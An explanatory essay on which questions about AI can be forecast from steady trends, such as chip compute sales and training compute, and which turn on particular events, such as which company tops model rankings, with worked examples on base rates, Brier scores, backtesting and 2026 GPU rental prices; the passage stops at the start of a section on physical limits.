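# Which questions about AI can be forecast from trends, and which turn on particular events

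## What is the difference between a trend-like and an event-like question about AI?

Some questions about artificial intelligence (AI) are much easier to forecast than others. A government might well want to know how much AI computing power chip companies will sell in 2028, and which company will have the best AI model on 31 December that year. A careful person can give a useful answer to the first question now, but for the second, nobody can do much better than list a few companies and give each a rough probability.

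Companies use computing power, or compute, to train and run AI systems. The compute that chip companies sell each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026. If that pace holds, sales in 2028 will be about six times those of 2026 (2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25). They will be four times as large if growth slows to twofold a year, and nine times as large if it rises to threefold. Even this wide range is useful to someone deciding how many power stations to build.

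The lead among models has changed hands much more often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* tracks it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Since then the lead has changed 17 times, and the median model has stayed on top for about seven weeks. At that pace, it will change at least a dozen more times by the end of 2028, though some changes will be between two models from the same company. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recounts how four companies each released a model that briefly topped the rankings within 25 days in late 2025. Yet Epoch AI found that the top score on its index, whichever model held it, has risen in nearly a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points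 a year, so the top score is easy to extrapolate even though the identity of the leader is not.

A **trend-like question** is about the value of a measured total or average that has moved fairly steadily, so a forecaster can extrapolate it with a usable error range. An **event-like question** is about whether or when one particular thing will happen, or who will do it, and past data allow only a rough estimate of the odds.

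Trend-like and event-like questions are the ends of a scale, and many questions fall between them. One example is how large the world's largest AI data center will be. The question is trend-like in that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, even as sites belonging to different companies took turns holding it. It is also event-like, because each record is set by a single building project that can be delayed, so whether the trend continues depends on a few construction schedules. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 holds the record, with computing capacity equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Two more doublings would bring the record to 6 million by early 2028, but Meta's Hyperion site, which Epoch AI expects to pass Colossus 2, should have 3.7 million by then.

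### Why totals are steadier than their parts

Suppose a hundred companies buy chips, and each will miss its own forecast for next year by about 30%, up or down, for its own reasons, such as a delayed building, a lost customer or a new chief executive. In the total, the overshoots offset most of the undershoots, so a forecaster doesn't have to know which companies will cut back. If the companies are equal in size and their errors are independent, the percentage error of the total is about 30% divided by the square root of the number of companies, or about 3% for a hundred companies.

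Having many buyers steadies the total only to the extent that they act independently. If a credit squeeze hits all hundred at once, the total falls by the same proportion as each buyer's purchases. AI chips have less of this protection than the imaginary case, because a single designer, Nvidia, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's count.

Totals also tend to change direction slowly, because customers order chips and start on buildings long before the chips arrive. The consultancy Deloitte therefore considered its industry figures for the next 12 months solid, but warned that 2027 and 2028 could differ sharply from expectations, for example if AI earns too little or power runs short.

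The winner of a race for first place depends on the gap between the leader and the nearest rival, so individual surprises don't average out. When the gap is small, moving a release date by a week can reverse the order. On 22 November 2026, Google led the text ranking of Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two models. Its best model scored 15 points higher than the best model from any other company, Meta's Muse Wonder. On a chess-style rating scale like Arena's, a 15-point lead means that voters prefer the leader in about 52 out of 100 comparisons.

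Some single cases can be predicted. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imaginary self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One system's failures depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, so a passenger who knows the road can predict whether the system will fail. Two others fail in no simple pattern. How event-like a question is therefore depends partly on what forecasters have thought to measure.

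### The forecaster's basic tools

Quantities that multiply every year are easiest to handle on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal multiplications and steady growth makes a straight line. If something grows by a factor *g* each year, its doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*. For fivefold growth that comes to 5.2 months. Another unit is the order of magnitude, a factor of ten; fivefold growth is 0.7 of an order of magnitude. Epoch AI gives its figures in all three forms:

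| Series | Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train the leading language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| Compute sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 |

The last column is the **drift** of each series, its average yearly growth on the logarithmic scale. **Volatility** is the typical size of the yearly departures from that drift. If volatility is 0.1 orders of magnitude, a typical year ends about 26% above or 21% below the trend line. If departures in different years are independent, they partly cancel, so the typical error after four years is 0.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.6, rather than the 0.4 that four such misses in the same direction would produce.

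This reasoning fails when the drift changes permanently, which forecasters call a **regime break**. According to Epoch AI, compute sold per quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Anyone who extended the 2023 pace for two years would have predicted a 36-fold rise, but the later pace gives a rise of about sixfold. There are hints of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant.

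A good forecast of a quantity has a **median**, the value the forecaster thinks the outcome is as likely to exceed as to fall below, and a **range** around it. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year, with a 90% range of 4 to 6. If the true rate is in that range and persists, training compute will grow by a factor of 16 to 36 in two years. Estimates of the present are uncertain too, and most of the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, so a Google TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, counts as 2.3.

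Trend-like questions can still get poor answers. Metaculus' *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028* (2025) showed an estimate of 64.8 million H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's estimate, chip companies had already sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and perhaps 16 million were running. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, in two years 16 million becomes 100 million and 20 million becomes 125 million. Unless the question's rules exclude many chips, the Metaculus figure looks too low by a third or more. Only three people had contributed to it, and it was a year old by late 2026. Still, anyone can spot the error well before 2028 by redoing the multiplication.

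Forecasts of events usually start from a **base rate**, which is how often events of the same class have happened, per year or per opportunity. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) lists the monthly winners on Polymarket, a site where people bet on which company will top the Arena ranking. Google won every month from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic won from February to September, and Google won again in October. The winner changed in 2 of 14 monthly steps, a base rate of one in seven.

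That base rate is quite informative about next month but nearly useless for 2028. If we treat the contest as one between two companies, with a one-in-seven chance of a switch each month, the current leader has an 86% chance of leading after one month, 57% after six months and 51% after a year. With more competitors, the long-run figure would be lower. The one-in-seven estimate is itself uncertain because it is based on only two changes.

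The word "best" also needs a definition. The written rules that settle a forecasting question are its **resolution criteria**. Under the criteria reproduced in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026*, the winner is the company whose model ranks first on Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 December. If an exact tie remains, alphabetical order decides, so Google would beat xAI. A rival betting site, Kalshi, takes bets on named models instead of companies. In September 2026, Anthropic won on Polymarket while every model that Kalshi had listed lost. The choice of ranking matters even more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth on Arena in late November, the same month that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* notes that bettors lose on such technicalities often enough to have coined a rude word for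 the victim. Trend-like questions need rules too, such as whether a chip counts as sold when it ships or when it is running. Changing such a rule usually shifts the answer by some percentage, whereas changing the rule for an event can turn a yes into a no.

Two measures help to judge forecasters afterwards. **Calibration** is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives things a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The **Brier score** is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* shows that about five months before the end of 2026, Polymarket traders gave Google a 12% chance of having the best model on 31 December. If Google does lead that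 day, the forecast will score (0.12 − 1)² = 0.77, much worse than always saying 50%. In late November traders gave Google 97% for that month's contest, a forecast that scores about 0.001 if correct. Hardly any money had gone into the early market with the 12% forecast, and things with a 12% chance still happen about one time in eight, so it takes many questions to tell whether a forecaster is poor or just unlucky.

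### Where the distinction comes from

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) drew a version of this distinction for language models. Developers train such a model to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. If they plot loss against compute, data or model size on logarithmic axes, the points fall almost exactly on a straight line over several orders of magnitude, so a company can estimate a larger model's loss before paying for it. Particular skills did not follow such lines. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where single days vary far more than seasonal averages. They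 chose their examples to illustrate abrupt jumps, so the examples show that jumps occur but not how common they are. They also argued that predictable loss makes larger models a safer investment, so companies keep building them, and the larger models then turn out to have abilities that nobody forecast.

Sarma and colleagues, writing for the American research organisation RAND, apply a similar distinction to national planning. They think compute trends, investment and the regular link between scale and loss have real predictive value. They would treat the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) as defence planners treat a crisis over Taiwan, preparing for it without first agreeing on the odds. Their work synthesises other people's forecasts, and language models drafted most of it for the researchers to check, so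 it is more useful as a statement of this position than as evidence for it.

Two claims depend on this distinction. The first is that forecasts made several years ahead should be more accurate on trend-like questions than on event-like ones. This could be false, since a series can look steady for years and then break. The second is that people should commit money and staff early where a trend gives them a usable range, and keep several responses ready where the outcome depends on a particular event. This advice could be wrong even if forecasters do much better on trends, because the questions they answer well may not be the ones that matter. For example, an estimate of 2028 chip sales that is accurate to within a factor of two is little help to someone whose plan depends on who buys the chips.

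## How can one tell which kind a question is?

Seven tests can help forecasters sort a question before they know its answer. The more of them a question passes, the more likely it is that past data will give a usable range, though each can mislead.

1. Many independent contributors make up the total, so their separate surprises partly cancel. But numerous contributors can still move together. More than a hundred firms that rent out or rent Nvidia's H100 chips answer the price survey run by the research firm SemiAnalysis, and until late 2025 most people in the market expected rents to keep falling as newer chips arrived. Instead, as SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) recounts, demand rose almost everywhere at once. The price of a one-year contract went from $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

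2. A long series exists, and people have measured it the same way throughout. Without that, a forecaster can't tell growth from a change of method. The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services. In November 2025 it began asking about any business function, and the share saying yes jumped from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the jump to uses in areas such as marketing and finance, which the old question had missed. A constant unit can mislead too. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies, and they note that television sets got much better over the years, so the price per set understates the progress.

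3. Growth is large beside the noise. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the drift of transistor costs was about twice their volatility, while for solar panels it was only two-thirds. If yearly changes follow a bell curve, transistor costs will rise in about one year in fifty and solar costs in one year in four. Fast growth is not enough by itself, because the technologies that improved faster were also noisier. A short window can hide growth as well: Epoch AI found that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips was nearly flat through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

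4. Physical or contractual inertia slows any change. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so most of those that open in 2028 will be ones that companies have already started or are about to start. The catch is that inertia in a quantity can make its price jumpier. By March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, customers had booked all the rental capacity due to open before late summer. Suppliers could not add chips quickly, so extra demand pushed up rents.

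5. The answer does not depend on a named actor or a sharp threshold. One person's decision has no average to settle towards, and a threshold can turn a tiny difference into the opposite answer. Some questions about named people are easy all the same. Hickman, in *How Not To Predict The Future* (2024), describes a question on INFER, a forecasting site that the US government uses, about whether Xi Jinping would still be general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party at the end of 2022. In September of that year the crowd gave it 94%. Hickman gave it 72%, after listing many ways he could lose the post and adding up a small probability for each. He kept it.

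6. People do not react much to the forecast itself. If forecasters announce that a disaster is likely, governments may prevent it, a problem that Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, raises for AI risk. But a reaction can also make a trend steadier. Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, became a target for the whole industry. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore's own view that it was more or less self-fulfilling, because companies knew they would fall behind if they left the curve.

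7. The resolution criteria are stable. In mid-October 2026 an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). "Is the price above $3?" had both answers on the same day. However, clear rules only make a question easy to score. INFER also asked whether Myanmar would hold national elections by the end of 2023, which is clear enough. As Hickman recounts, the crowd went from 35% to 58% in under a month after the ruling junta published election rules, then drifted down to about zero by December.

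### Backtesting

When a record is long enough, a forecaster can check directly whether extrapolation works by running a **backtest**, and the result should override the seven tests. The forecaster picks a past year, extrapolates using only the data up to that year, and compares the forecast with what happened, then repeats the exercise for the next year.

Farmer and Lafond did this for 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, each fitted to only the five most recent yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as their model predicted, once they accounted for good and bad years coming in runs. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless. Beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that costs fell a little more slowly than forecast.

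To judge a backtest, the forecaster needs something to beat. The simplest rival is a forecast of no change, which gives the **skill score**:

Skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the extrapolation ÷ mean squared error of a "no change" forecast)

An extrapolation scores 1 if it is perfect, 0 if it is no better than assuming no change, and below 0 if it is worse. For quantities that change multiplicatively, the errors should be measured on a logarithmic scale.

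Positive skill doesn't guarantee a useful forecast. For example, quarterly compute sales grow 6.25-fold in two years at their recent pace. If that pace continues, a forecast of no change will be off by 0.80 orders of magnitude. A forecast of a ninefold rise will be off by 0.16, so its skill will be 1 − 0.16²/0.80² = 0.96. A forecast of a 36-fold rise, which the 2023 pace implies, will be off by 0.76. Its skill will still be just under 0.1, even though it is almost six times too high.

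H100 rents give a negative example. Suppose that in October 2025 a forecaster expected the $1.70 price to fall another 10% by March, to $1.53. The actual price of $2.35 was 54% above that forecast but only 38% above the October price, and the skill works out at about −0.76. (These examples use one forecast each, to keep the arithmetic short. A real backtest averages the squared errors of many.)

A quantity can be easy to forecast even when extrapolating its trend has little skill. Farmer and Lafond note that over 150 years the inflation-adjusted price of coal stayed within a factor of about three and had no long-term trend. Extrapolation would have had little or no skill, but "about what it costs now" would have been a decent forecast. The skill score measures whether the trend improves the forecast, so you also need the size of the errors to judge whether the forecast is good enough to use.

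Most AI series are too short to test forecasts this way. With five yearly changes in each fit, seven yearly values allow one test forecast and ten values allow ten. Epoch AI's growth estimate for total AI computing capacity starts in 2022, so its yearly values allow none. Quarterly values allow more, but they all come from a single boom, and the forecasts overlap. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) warns that this overlap keeps errors from one series from being independent, so it simulates many artificial data sets to see how much the errors vary by chance. For most AI questions, forecasters must rely on the seven tests and on the record of older technologies.

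### How wording changes the kind

Suppose a good forecast of some total has a median of 100 and a typical error of a factor of 2, so the outcome has about a two-in-three chance of falling between 50 and 200. Someone then turns the total into a yes-or-no question.

Suppose a forecaster's median estimate of some total is 100. "Will it be above 100?" then gets 50%. The expected Brier score of a well-calibrated probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which here is 0.25, the same as for a person who knows nothing about the subject. "Will it be above 300?" gets about 6%, because 300 is 1.6 typical errors above the median on a logarithmic scale, and the expected score improves to about 0.05. The forecaster knows exactly as much in both cases, but moving the threshold from the median to a remote value makes a forecast of the same well-understood total look very skilled instead of no better than a coin toss.

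Another problem with remote thresholds is that a modest disagreement about volatility, which is hard to estimate from a short record, can greatly change the odds of passing them. The chance of passing 300 is only 0.3% if the typical error is a factor of 1.5, but 16%, about fifty times as high, if it is a factor of 3. Asking for the amount, with a range, avoids both problems.

### Eight questions

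The table applies the seven tests to eight questions as they stood in December 2026. "Yes" means the question passes the test, which is evidence that it can be forecast from trends. The ratings are judgments, and adding them up would be a mistake because one failure can outweigh several passes.

| Question | Many contributors | Long, consistent record | Growth beats noise | Inertia | No single actor or threshold | Little reaction | Stable rules | Kind |
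|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much AI chip computing power will companies sell in 2028? | partly | partly | yes | yes | yes | partly | partly | Trend-like |
| What will it cost to rent an H100 at the end of 2027? | partly | partly | no | no | yes | no | partly | Borderline |
| What share of US firms will use AI at the end of 2027? | yes | no | partly | yes | yes | yes | partly | Mostly trend-like |
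| What will be the top score on a named benchmark at the end of 2027? | partly | partly | yes | no | yes | no | partly | Borderline |
| Which company will top a named index on a set date? | no | partly | no | no | no | partly | partly | Event-like |
| Will anyone settle P versus NP by 2030? | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | Event-like |
| Will the European Commission fine an AI company by 2028? | no | no | no | partly | no | no | partly | Event-like |
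| Will China blockade Taiwan by 2030? | no | no | no | no | no | no | partly | Event-like |

Even chip sales, the best case, pass only three tests outright. Nvidia's share is so large that there are few contributors to the total, which Epoch AI has to estimate from company accounts, prices, analysts' figures and press reports. The rules also need care. Sempere points out that a multiplication followed by an addition can count as one operation or two, which alone changes the answer by up to a factor of two. The latest data are also hard to interpret. Epoch AI suggests that the possible slowdown in sales may just be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the quarter that ended in July.

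The H100 rental price is the hardest to classify. It looks like a trend question because it is a market average with a record going back to 2023, but the trend reversed in late 2025. Companies that rent out chips also react to rising prices by buying hardware early, which SemiAnalysis argues tightens supply and pushes prices up further. The best forecast for the end of 2027 is probably near the current price, with a wide range on both sides. A question writer can still make clear how the question will be resolved by naming an index. The one in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* combines many price sources and is designed not to jump when the mix of sources changes. Futures contracts would provide a public forecast on which traders stake money. The exchange operator CME Group hoped to launch some in early October 2026, but Campbell, in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures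 Push Stalls at the CFTC*, reported that regulators would not approve them in time.

The share of firms using AI lacks a consistent record, yet it is fairly easy to forecast a few months ahead, partly because the Census Bureau also asks firms about their plans. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the actual share at the end of June was close to that, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Firms' plans were a slightly less accurate guide the next time. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that around the turn of 2026, 18% of firms used AI and plans implied 22% within six months. In May, with that period nearly over, the share had stayed between 17% and 20%, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). An error of a few percentage points is tolerable for most purposes. The choice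 of measure matters more, because the 18% becomes 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

Top benchmark scores often rise smoothly, but they cannot pass 100%, and companies train their models to do well on the tests. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, with the best models bunched near the top. Next year's score is therefore easier to forecast from trends on a new benchmark than on one where models already score near the maximum.

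Two of the event-like questions are easy to misclassify. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Many people work on it independently, so it seems to pass the first test. But their efforts do not average out, because one correct proof settles the question regardless of the other attempts. The classification of the question about a fine depends heavily on its wording. If a competition fine on Google counts, the Commission's past cases supply a base rate. If only a fine under the EU's AI Act counts, there is hardly any record, and companies that expect a fine may change their conduct to avoid it.

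### Is the sorting only hindsight?

A sceptic can object that people call a series a trend because it has not broken yet, and call the break an event when it happens. "Trends are easy to forecast" would then be true by definition, and would not help anyone tell in advance which questions are easy to forecast.

The objection partly applies even to Farmer and Lafond's careful work. They dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because the full record showed no statistically significant improvement. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the early years of nuclear power could not have used that filter, and for several decades expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three. So the backtest shows how well extrapolation works for technologies that turned out to improve, which is an easier task than real forecasters face.

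An unbroken record is also weaker evidence than it looks. A series with a 10% chance of breaking each year has a 59% chance of lasting five years without a break. Sempere makes the same point about forecasters. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, forecasters who say 0% will have a better track record than those who say 2% until it happens, and it has an even chance of taking 34 years or more.

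Forecasters can apply the tests in advance and write down the results. A useful record would contain the question and its rules, the ratings, the forecast range and the years of data behind it. The years matter because a forecaster who can choose the data series and starting year afterwards can make almost any trend look good. For example, Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which compounds to 11-fold in two years. Quarterly chip sales, at their pace since 2024, would grow sixfold in the same time. Part of the difference arises because the first series measures a stock of chips and the second a flow of new ones.

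Such a record lets people check whether the sorting works. If the questions rated trend-like miss their ranges about as often as the rest, the tests do not separate the two kinds. The claim that H100 rents would have failed several tests in October 2025, while they were still falling, is also hindsight unless somebody wrote it down then. Recording the ratings will not reveal a break before it comes, but it lets people calculate what share of the series they rated trend-like later broke, and use that base rate when they set the next ranges.

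## How far ahead can compute, hardware prices and training costs be extrapolated?

A forecast of training compute three years ahead will typically be wrong by a factor of about three to six, but it is still useful because compute should grow more than a hundredfold in that time. The performance a dollar buys in new chips has a fairly steady long-run trend, though single years differ widely from it. Extrapolating rents for chips already in data centers is close to hopeless because they can double in six weeks.

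### What the series measure

The table gives Epoch AI's growth estimates, with 90% ranges for the two series that have them.

| Series | Growth per year | 90% range | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5× | 4× to 6× | Operations used to train the top five language models, since 2020 |
| Compute sold | 2.5× | | Combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 |
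| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.36× to 1.66× | Peak performance of the chips sold each quarter, divided by what buyers paid, 2023 to 2025 |
| Training cost | 3.5× | | Cost of training a frontier model |

If training compute grows fivefold a year while training cost grows 3.5-fold, each dollar must buy about 1.43 times as much compute every year, which is close to the 1.49 times implied by chip prices. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 78% of the growth in training compute, so extrapolating that growth mostly means extrapolating the budgets of a few companies.

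To calculate performance per dollar, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so that chips working at different precisions are comparable. It then adds up the performance of all the chips sold in a quarter, across 24 types, and divides by their total price in 2025 dollars. For most types it uses one price throughout, roughly what buyers paid when the chip first shipped in volume. The main exception is Nvidia's H100, which it prices at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025.

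The series records Google's and Amazon's chips at the price those companies pay their manufacturing partners. That price includes no retail margin, so the chips look cheap. Google has recently begun selling its chips to outside customers. If the series records those sales at market prices, measured performance per dollar could fall without any change in the hardware.

The range of 36% to 66% a year reflects uncertainty about the average growth rate from 2023 to 2025, and isn't a forecast for next year. Growth in both individual years fell outside it. Performance per dollar rose 23% between chips bought in 2023 and those bought in 2024, and 91% between 2024 and 2025. Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was at launch in 2016. That is also 49% a year over nine years, which gives the trend some longer-term support, although two chips are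 a small sample.

### How errors grow with the horizon

The standard model for such series is a **random walk with drift** on the logarithm. Each year the series moves by its drift plus a random surprise, and the next year starts from wherever it has ended up:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y* is the logarithm of the quantity, *μ* is the drift and *n* is the year's surprise, whose typical size is the volatility *s*. A bad year therefore lowers the whole future path. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons, than fitting a straight line and expecting the series to return to it.

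To forecast *h* years ahead, one takes the latest value and adds *h* times the average yearly change over the past *m* years. In that average all the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the first and last, so an odd starting year can distort the forecast. The variance of the error is

*s*²(*h* + *h*²/*m*)

The *s*²*h* part comes from future surprises. There will be *h* of them, each with variance *s*², and because they are independent, their variances add up. This error would remain even if the forecaster knew the true drift.

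The *s*²*h*²/*m* part comes from misjudging the drift. The drift is estimated as the average of *m* yearly changes, which has variance *s*²/*m*. The same error is added every year, so after *h* years it is *h* times as large and its variance is *h*² times as large. More years of data shrink this part. It equals the part from future surprises when *h* = *m* and exceeds it when *h* is larger, which is a good reason to distrust forecasts that cover more years than the data does.

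Training compute has a drift of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, based on six yearly changes since 2020. The central forecast for three years ahead is therefore 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 orders of magnitude, or 126-fold growth. If the volatility is 0.2 orders of magnitude (an assumption, not an estimate), the standard error is 0.2 × √(3 + 9/6) = 0.42, a factor of 2.7 either way. Growth then has about a two-in-three chance of being between 47-fold and 335-fold, and a 90% chance of being between about 25-fold and 630-fold.

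Those ranges are probably too narrow, for two reasons. Forecasters usually have to estimate volatility from the same few years, and Farmer and Lafond show that this multiplies the expected squared error by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is 5/3 when *m* is 6. In their backtests, runs of good and bad years then roughly doubled the squared errors. The last column applies both corrections. It is rough because the doubling comes from fits to five yearly changes in the costs of other technologies.

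| Years ahead | Central growth | Typical error, simple formula | Typical error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5× | factor of 1.6 | factor of 2.5 |
| 2 | 25× | factor of 2.1 | factor of 4 |
| 3 | 126× | factor of 2.7 | factor of 6 |
| 5 | 3,200× | factor of 4 | factor of 13 |
| 10 | 10,000,000× | factor of 11 | factor of 77 |

The forecast error depends heavily on the assumed volatility, and the evidence on volatility conflicts. If yearly surprises are independent, Epoch AI's range of 4 to 6 for the growth rate fits a volatility of about 0.13, which would cut the three-year error in the simple formula to a factor of 1.9. In Farmer and Lafond's data, volatility was 0.10 orders of magnitude for transistor costs and 0.17 for computer memory. But faster-improving technologies were noisier, and the curves Farmer and Lafond fitted would give a series with a drift of 0.7 a volatility between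 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.3, the three-year error would be a factor of 4.3. That estimate extrapolates well beyond their data, since DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology they studied, had only about half that drift.

The data on chip performance per dollar include only two yearly changes, with an average improvement of about 53% a year and a volatility of 0.14 orders of magnitude. The simple formula gives a likely improvement of 5% to 125% for the following year, and even this range treats a volatility estimated from two numbers as exact.

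### What happened to prices in 2026

So far, then, prices of new chips look trend-like over several years. In 2026, however, much of what buyers actually paid went up.

A shortage of memory was one cause of the rise in server prices. *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August the firms that assemble servers for Microsoft, Google, Oracle and others warned these customers that many systems with Nvidia chips would cost over 15% more from early 2027. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, the main working memory in computers, and their output was growing more slowly than demand from AI. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after production costs, but did not absorb the increase. *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that by November some server makers were raising prices by up to 45% months after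 customers had signed contracts. Financial firms still paid, because they valued the compute more than the extra cost. Signed contracts normally make prices predictable, but they gave these buyers little protection.

Epoch AI's series for performance per dollar could not show any of this, because it ends in 2025, mostly uses each chip's launch price, and leaves out the rest of the server.

The increases are small compared with the long-run trend. If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, a 15% price rise cancels about four months of progress and a 45% rise cancels about eleven. In Farmer and Lafond's 37 years of data, the cost of DRAM fell by about 36% in a typical year, but it varied enough that a rise would be expected in about one year in eight. A shortage is therefore weak evidence that the trend has ended, though it is still a serious problem for anyone who has to buy servers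 in 2027.

Rents moved much further. The hourly rent of Nvidia's B200 rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later, according to Tunguz, an investor who follows the index published by the compute-trading platform Ornn. By 7 September it was $6.75, the Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The rent had almost tripled in six months, enough to cancel 2.7 years of progress in performance per dollar. The rent of the older H100 rose 22% in a month, to $3.28, apparently because companies that could not get enough newer chips turned to old ones.

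Tunguz observed that jumps in the B200's price tended to coincide with major model releases. The releases may cause the jumps, since new models bring new users. But companies now release leading models so often that a jump at almost any time would fall near a release.

The rise in rental prices was uneven, and by late autumn it was partly reversing. The cloud company Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 at the start of October, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, but completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 on one index in the middle of the month. In late November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from $15.50 to about $11, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic had handed chips back, and curbs on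 Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips could free up more capacity.

Silicon Data, which tracks GPU rental prices, found that the B200's spot price (the price for immediate use without a long contract) was 28% higher in November than in May. A forecast made in May for November would have been poor whether it extended the spring surge or assumed the decline that most people had expected a year earlier.

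### Why launch prices and market prices behave differently

A chip's launch price depends mainly on what it costs to make and on the seller's margin. Engineers improve the design with each generation, and the seller has to offer more performance per dollar to persuade customers to replace chips that still work. These forces act over years, whereas rental prices depend on how many chips customers want that month and how many are available. Supply can't grow quickly, so when demand jumps, rental prices rise until enough customers decide not to rent.

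A small forecasting error in demand or supply can become a large error in the price. Suppose the supply of compute grows 2.5-fold in a year, while demand at unchanged prices triples. Demand then exceeds supply by 20%. If a 10% price increase makes customers cut their use by only about 5%, the price has to rise by 44% to bring demand back into line with supply (1.2² = 1.44). A forecaster who expected both to grow 2.5-fold would have been right about supply and moderately wrong about demand, but would have missed the entire price rise.

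When chips are plentiful, rents should follow the cost of new hardware. If new chips do the same work for a third less each year, owners of old chips have to cut their rents by about a third a year to compete. When new chips are sold out, they don't have to. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* gives another reason old chips may keep their value. Companies can run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on rented older hardware, and the cheapest such model does a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. Ornn makes its money from the rental market, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion. Rents in 2026 don't show whether it is right, because a shortage would have raised them whatever the long-run value of old chips.

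Comparing rental prices across contract lengths helps to separate a temporary shortage from a trend. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reported, from Silicon Data's figures, that between May and November the spot price of a B200 rose 28%, while the price of a 12-month contract rose 22% and that of a 24-month contract 14%. If the two contracts cost about the same per hour in May, a 24-month customer in November was in effect paying 22% more for the first year but only about 6% more for the second. Buyers and sellers seem to have expected most of the shortage to pass.

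Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, found an even larger gap between short and long contracts for whole data centers. Customers paid about $40 million a year per megawatt on contracts of three to six months, but only $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year contracts. Building costs, spread over five years, were $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year per megawatt, so the cheapest long contracts were priced close to the cost of construction. The cost of building is probably a better starting point than the latest spot price for forecasting rents several years ahead.

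### Using physical and financial limits as ceilings

A fitted curve contains no information about whether the world can supply what it implies. Forecasters can check this separately, by listing the inputs that compute needs and asking how much each could support:

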